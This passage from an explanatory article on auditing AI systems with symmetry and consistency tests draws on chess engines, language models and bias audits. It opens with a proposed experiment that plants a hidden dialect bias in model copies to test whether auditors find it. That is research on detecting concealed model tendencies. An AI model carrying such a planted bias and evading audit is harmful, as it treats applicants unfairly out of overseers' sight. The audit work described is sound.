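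A direct test could use several copies of one model, each with a planted tendency to reject applicants who write in a certain dialect. Half of the copies would run behind software that deletes names. All auditors would have the same budget and no hint of the planted tendency, but only some would know about the software. This would separate the effect of the guarantee from the effect of believing in it. If the concealment argument is right, auditors who know that names can't matter will find the dialect bias less often, because they will consider group bias settled. If the defenders of exact guarantees are right, those auditors will find it more often, because they will no longer be using their budget to test names.

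## How can auditors test for asymmetries that nobody specified?

An auditor with no particular fault in mind can still run thousands of tests, because a symmetry test requires only a relation that the right answers must satisfy, not the answers themselves. Nobody knows the exact value of a typical chess position, but swapping the colors and the turn can't change the chances of the player to move. If a program gives that player a 70% chance of winning in one version and 40% in the other, at least one estimate is wrong.

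Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Segura, Towey and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic testing*, describe it as a way to find failures by checking relations among several runs of a program, instead of checking a single output. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use it for tasks where people can't judge individual answers. For two inputs, their rules have the form

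if P(x₁, x₂), then Q(y₁, y₂)

where P is a relation between the inputs and Q is the relation that must then hold between their right answers, y₁ and y₂. For an invariant task, P is x₂ = gx₁ and Q is y₁ = y₂. Other rules don't involve a symmetry. For example, a worse criminal record should never help a defendant get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail but changed that decision when the researchers made the record worse.

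### Rotated and color-swapped positions in Leela

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela with a search of 400 positions per evaluation. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Test | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
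| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the colors and the turn | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela's classic input format imposes the color swap but not rotations, so the results fit the idea that Leela is most consistent under the symmetries its designers built in.

But the two tests used different positions and different measures. For rotations and reflections, the researchers generated 200,000 artificial positions with four pieces on each side, applied seven transformations to each, and kept the largest difference. For the color swap, they took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games and made one comparison for each.

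The difference in measures can account for only part of the gap. If the largest of seven differences exceeds 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, a single transformation must exceed it in at least 20.2 / 7 = 2.9% of cases on average. That is still about seven times the rate for the color swap. The two tests also used different positions, and removing that difference would require a color-swap test on the same pawnless positions.

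The color-swap rate is also slightly above zero. Leela's side-to-move plane and the search could both contribute to this, and the study did not separate their effects.

Large failures were rare. In one example from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

### Stockfish shows the opposite pattern

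Fluri and colleagues ran the same tests on Stockfish 15.1, using either its neural network or an older handwritten evaluation function. The table gives the share of differences above 0.05. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish outputs a 100% chance of winning once its estimate is high enough, which inflates the differences.

| Evaluation | Positions searched | Swap colors | Rotate or reflect |
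|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 81,000 | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| Hand-written | 81,000 | 25.8% | 25.9% |
| Hand-written | 4.1 million | 16.4% | 3.7% |

The high color-swap rate is surprising because Stockfish's network also accounts for whose turn it is, at least in the 2020 version that syzygy described.

Much of the inconsistency in the table seems to come from the search. Replacing the neural network with the hand-written evaluation function hardly changed the color-swap rate at the same amount of search, while searching about 50 times as many positions lowered the rate from 25.8% to 16.4%. But for rotations, the evaluation function also made a large difference.

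Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, traced an asymmetry in Stockfish to the order in which it lists legal moves. That order is arbitrary, and flipping the board changes it. Once Stockfish has found a good move, it skips lines that can't improve on it, so the order affects which lines it examines. The researchers changed the program to list a flipped position's moves in the order matching the original position's.

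In searches 10 half-moves deep, this completely removed 95.4% of the color-swap differences on random positions and 64% on positions from real games. In searches 20 half-moves deep, it completely removed only 10% on random positions and 5% on game positions, although about half of the differences became small.

Move order is a proven cause of inconsistency in shallow searches and probably contributed to the 25.0%. But Fluri and colleagues limited the number of positions searched, not the depth, so the percentages from the shallow searches don't apply to theirs. Neither study explains why the neural version did so much better on rotated positions than on color-swapped ones.

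### Does a failed test reveal a fault?

Martin and colleagues argue that these differences result from how chess engines search and are not bugs. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish searched 20 half-moves deep and evaluated White as ahead by 0.66 pawns. When the colors were swapped, it evaluated the same side, now Black, as ahead by 2.17 pawns. The two evaluations roughly agreed at depths of 19 and 21, and at every depth from 25 to 30.

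Deeper search alone did not make Stockfish consistent. On a data set that included random positions, endgames and checkmate puzzles, searching deeper made color-swap failures more common. Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper on positions from real games. For 21,000 such positions at a depth of 20, the failure rate for left-right flips averaged 3.4% across tolerances and was close to zero for differences of more than 0.3 pawns. When Stockfish analyzed 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, the differences disappeared beyond some depth in every case.

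Matching the move order would slow Stockfish down without making it play better, so Martin and colleagues see no reason to fix the mismatch. This is a good reason not to treat every failed test as a defect, even though two different values for equivalent positions can't both be right. It also shows that auditors should use realistic inputs and the same settings as the system's users.

Auditors can also check whether the differences favor one side. Suppose the evaluations in 1,000 color-swapped pairs typically differ by 0.1. If the direction is random, the average signed difference should be within about 0.006 of zero. An average of 0.02 in White's favor would be strong evidence of a bias, even though it is smaller than most of the individual differences.

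Testing the evaluation function without the search gives clearer results. In a full search, the table that stores earlier results can lead to different scores for a position and its flipped version even when the evaluation function has no bug, as a programmer called Miguel points out in the forum thread *Position flipping*. Miguel describes flipping the position at every evaluation while debugging, and says this caught bugs early. Another contributor to the thread, asanjuan, found three more bugs in an evaluation function by flipping 17,000 positions. A Stockfish developer in the same thread had found no use for the test in years.

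### Language models and misleading averages

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 500 pawnless chess positions and the same positions rotated 180 degrees. Each position was a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and the models had to estimate White's advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers counted a pair as consistent if the two estimates were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight.

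The best model was consistent on only 10.6% of the pairs. The table compares three of the six.

| Model | Average difference, in centipawns | Pairs used for the average | Consistent pairs, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 104 | 53 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 366 | 14 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 32 | 8 |

DeepSeek Chat has the lowest average in the table but also the fewest consistent pairs. The average excludes every pair in which a model returned a refusal or reported a forced checkmate, which removed 468 of DeepSeek Chat's 500 pairs. GPT-5.1 looks worst because it gave ordinary scores more often, so the average includes more of its failures.

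Many of the missing answers were failures too. Across all six models, 1,367 rotated positions received no score, compared with 355 of the originals. In 818 cases, the response included the claim that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each color. The models often seem to have parsed the rotated text incorrectly before they could evaluate the position.

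The test has some weaknesses. Rotation removed castling rights from 223 of the pairs, so the positions in those pairs were only approximately equivalent, although Stockfish's two evaluations for every pair had to be within 80 centipawns of each other. The positions were unusual because the researchers made them by playing random moves and deleting the pawns. Newer models have superseded those in the study, so its figures aren't reliable estimates for current ones.

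### List what the system does to its inputs

These studies and the earlier cases suggest a procedure for auditing a system with an imposed symmetry. It combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately, so its overall success rate is unknown.

The auditor starts by listing every transformation that the system or its designers apply. Some come before the network, such as turning a page upright or deleting a name. Others are part of the network, such as tied weights, padding and downsampling, and a few are applied to its output, such as flipping a chess move back. The list should also include training augmentations. For each entry, the auditor notes whether the symmetry is exact, which parts of the system it covers, and whether the right answer has the same symmetry. The code is a better source than a written description, as the conflicting accounts of Leela's castling planes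 showed.

Next, the auditor runs identical inputs more than once. If the outputs vary, a difference between the outputs for x and gx may be partly noise. When Fluri and colleagues asked language models to forecast events, they found that such noise explained less than 20% of the large differences between answers to reworded questions.

### Test on both sides of the canonicalizer

Testing the complete system shows what users will experience, but a canonicalizer can hide a weakness in the network behind it. Suppose a canonicalizer leaves 2% of scanned pages sideways, and the network misreads 60% of sideways pages. The system then misreads 1.2% of all pages because they are sideways, and a test with 100 pages has a 30% chance of finding none of these errors. If the auditor bypasses the canonicalizer and gives the network 100 sideways pages, it will misread about 60. The auditor then knows to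 look for pages that the canonicalizer leaves sideways.

Testing only the network isn't enough either, because it would miss a mistake in the code that prepares the input or converts the output back.

Auditors need to test ties in the canonicalizer separately. Pikafish, a program for Chinese chess, mirrors positions so that its network receives only positions with the king on one half of the board. According to a reply to Klamath233 in *NNUE Weight Symmetry*, the network is asymmetric only when the king is on the middle file. Mirroring doesn't move a king on that file, so the king's position can't determine which version to use. In other systems, random sampling may produce few exact ties, so the auditor should construct some, along with inputs just to either side of them.

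### Try transformations outside the declared group

Auditors can start with the symmetries the designer imposed, then test others. For a chess program that imposes the color swap, an auditor can flip the board left to right when castling is no longer possible, rotate pawnless positions, or describe the same position in a different format. Hu and colleagues tried the last of these by replacing the chess notation with an equivalent description in words. Depending on the model, 54.2% to 97.4% of pairs were consistent.

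The auditor should look for further ideas in the raw inputs, before a canonicalizer has removed anything.

Auditors can also test whether a model's predictions change when they should. If a chemist knows that two mirror-image molecules smell different, a model that predicts the same smell for both must be wrong about at least one. This test can catch an unsuitable symmetry that an ordinary invariance test would miss.

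### Train a classifier on the activations

Auditors can use a classifier to look for asymmetries without a list of suspected behaviours. The network that detected flipped photographs worked from the pictures themselves. An auditor can train a similar classifier on the activations of the system under test to find out which differences remain inside it.

The auditor records one layer's activations for several thousand inputs and their transformed copies. The auditor then trains a classifier on most of these pairs to identify the transformed copy, and tests it on the rest. If the classifier were only guessing, it would get between about 470 and 530 of 1,000 test pairs right in 95% of tests.

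A higher score is expected in an equivariant layer, which has to keep track of the transformation, but in a layer that should be invariant, it is a sign that the invariance may have failed.

A rare asymmetry may barely change the total score. If the classifier recognizes an asymmetry in 1% of 1,000 pairs and guesses on the rest, it will get about 505 right, which is close to chance. The auditor should therefore examine the pairs on which the classifier is most confident. These might reveal a feature like the mark on the dog's collar, which the auditor can remove from the activations to see whether the network uses it.

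### Search for the worst cases

Random tests are inefficient when failures are rare, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for failures in Leela. The algorithm started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and scored each one by how much Leela's evaluation changed after a half-turn of the board. It then selected high-scoring positions, exchanged pieces between them, and made small random changes. It started again after at most 20 rounds and stopped once it had tested 50,000 positions.

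| Difference in evaluation | Random positions | Genetic algorithm, first run |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% |

The algorithm found nine times as many of the largest failures as random testing did, but fewer small ones. An auditor who counted only differences above 0.05 would have concluded that the algorithm performed worse.

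Access to a network's internals can also help auditors find asymmetries. Fluri and colleagues studied a classifier that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact that the network's last attention layer weighted most heavily flipped half of the "no violation" predictions.

The audit report should include the worst pairs themselves, so that specialists can judge whether they matter. It should also give the failure rate at several thresholds, count refusals separately, and break the results down by type of input, because a single average can hide all of this.

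### How many clean pairs are enough?

If each random pair fails with probability p, the chance that n independent pairs all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

p = 3/n

| Pairs tested without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
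|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

If an auditor tests 3,000 pairs and finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about one in 1,000. At that rate, a system used a million times a day could fail 1,000 times a day. If the auditor finds one failure among n pairs, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

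The limit is much weaker for a small group of inputs. If 1% of job applications contain a phrase that triggers unfair treatment, 3,000 random applications include only about 30 with that phrase. Even if all 30 pass, the failure rate within the group could still be nearly 10%. If the auditor suspects the phrase and tests 3,000 applications that contain it without finding a failure, the limit falls to 0.1%.

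Testing several transformations also weakens the conclusion. With seven transformations and 3,000 clean pairs for each, each 0.1% limit holds with 95% confidence on its own, but the confidence that all seven hold could be as low as 65%. Raising each limit to about 4.9/n, where n is the number of pairs per transformation, restores 95% confidence for the whole set.

These calculations assume that the pairs are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive. They don't apply to an adversarial search, which chooses inputs to cause failures. Its failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, and finding no failures doesn't set an upper limit on that rate.

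### What a clean result can miss

An invariance test misses any error that is the same for x and gx, as with the mirror-image drug. When the outputs differ, the test doesn't identify which one is wrong or whether the error would harm anyone. To find out, the auditor needs measurements, expert judgment or a stronger system for comparison.

A clean result also covers only the transformations the auditor tried. Possible transformations are unlimited, so no sample of pairs can bound failures under a transformation that nobody has thought of.

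Better results on one test may not carry over to another. In forecasting experiments, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of large contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. For reworded versions of the same question, the share of large differences rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That is only five more failures among 104 questions, so the rise could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the improvement had carried over.
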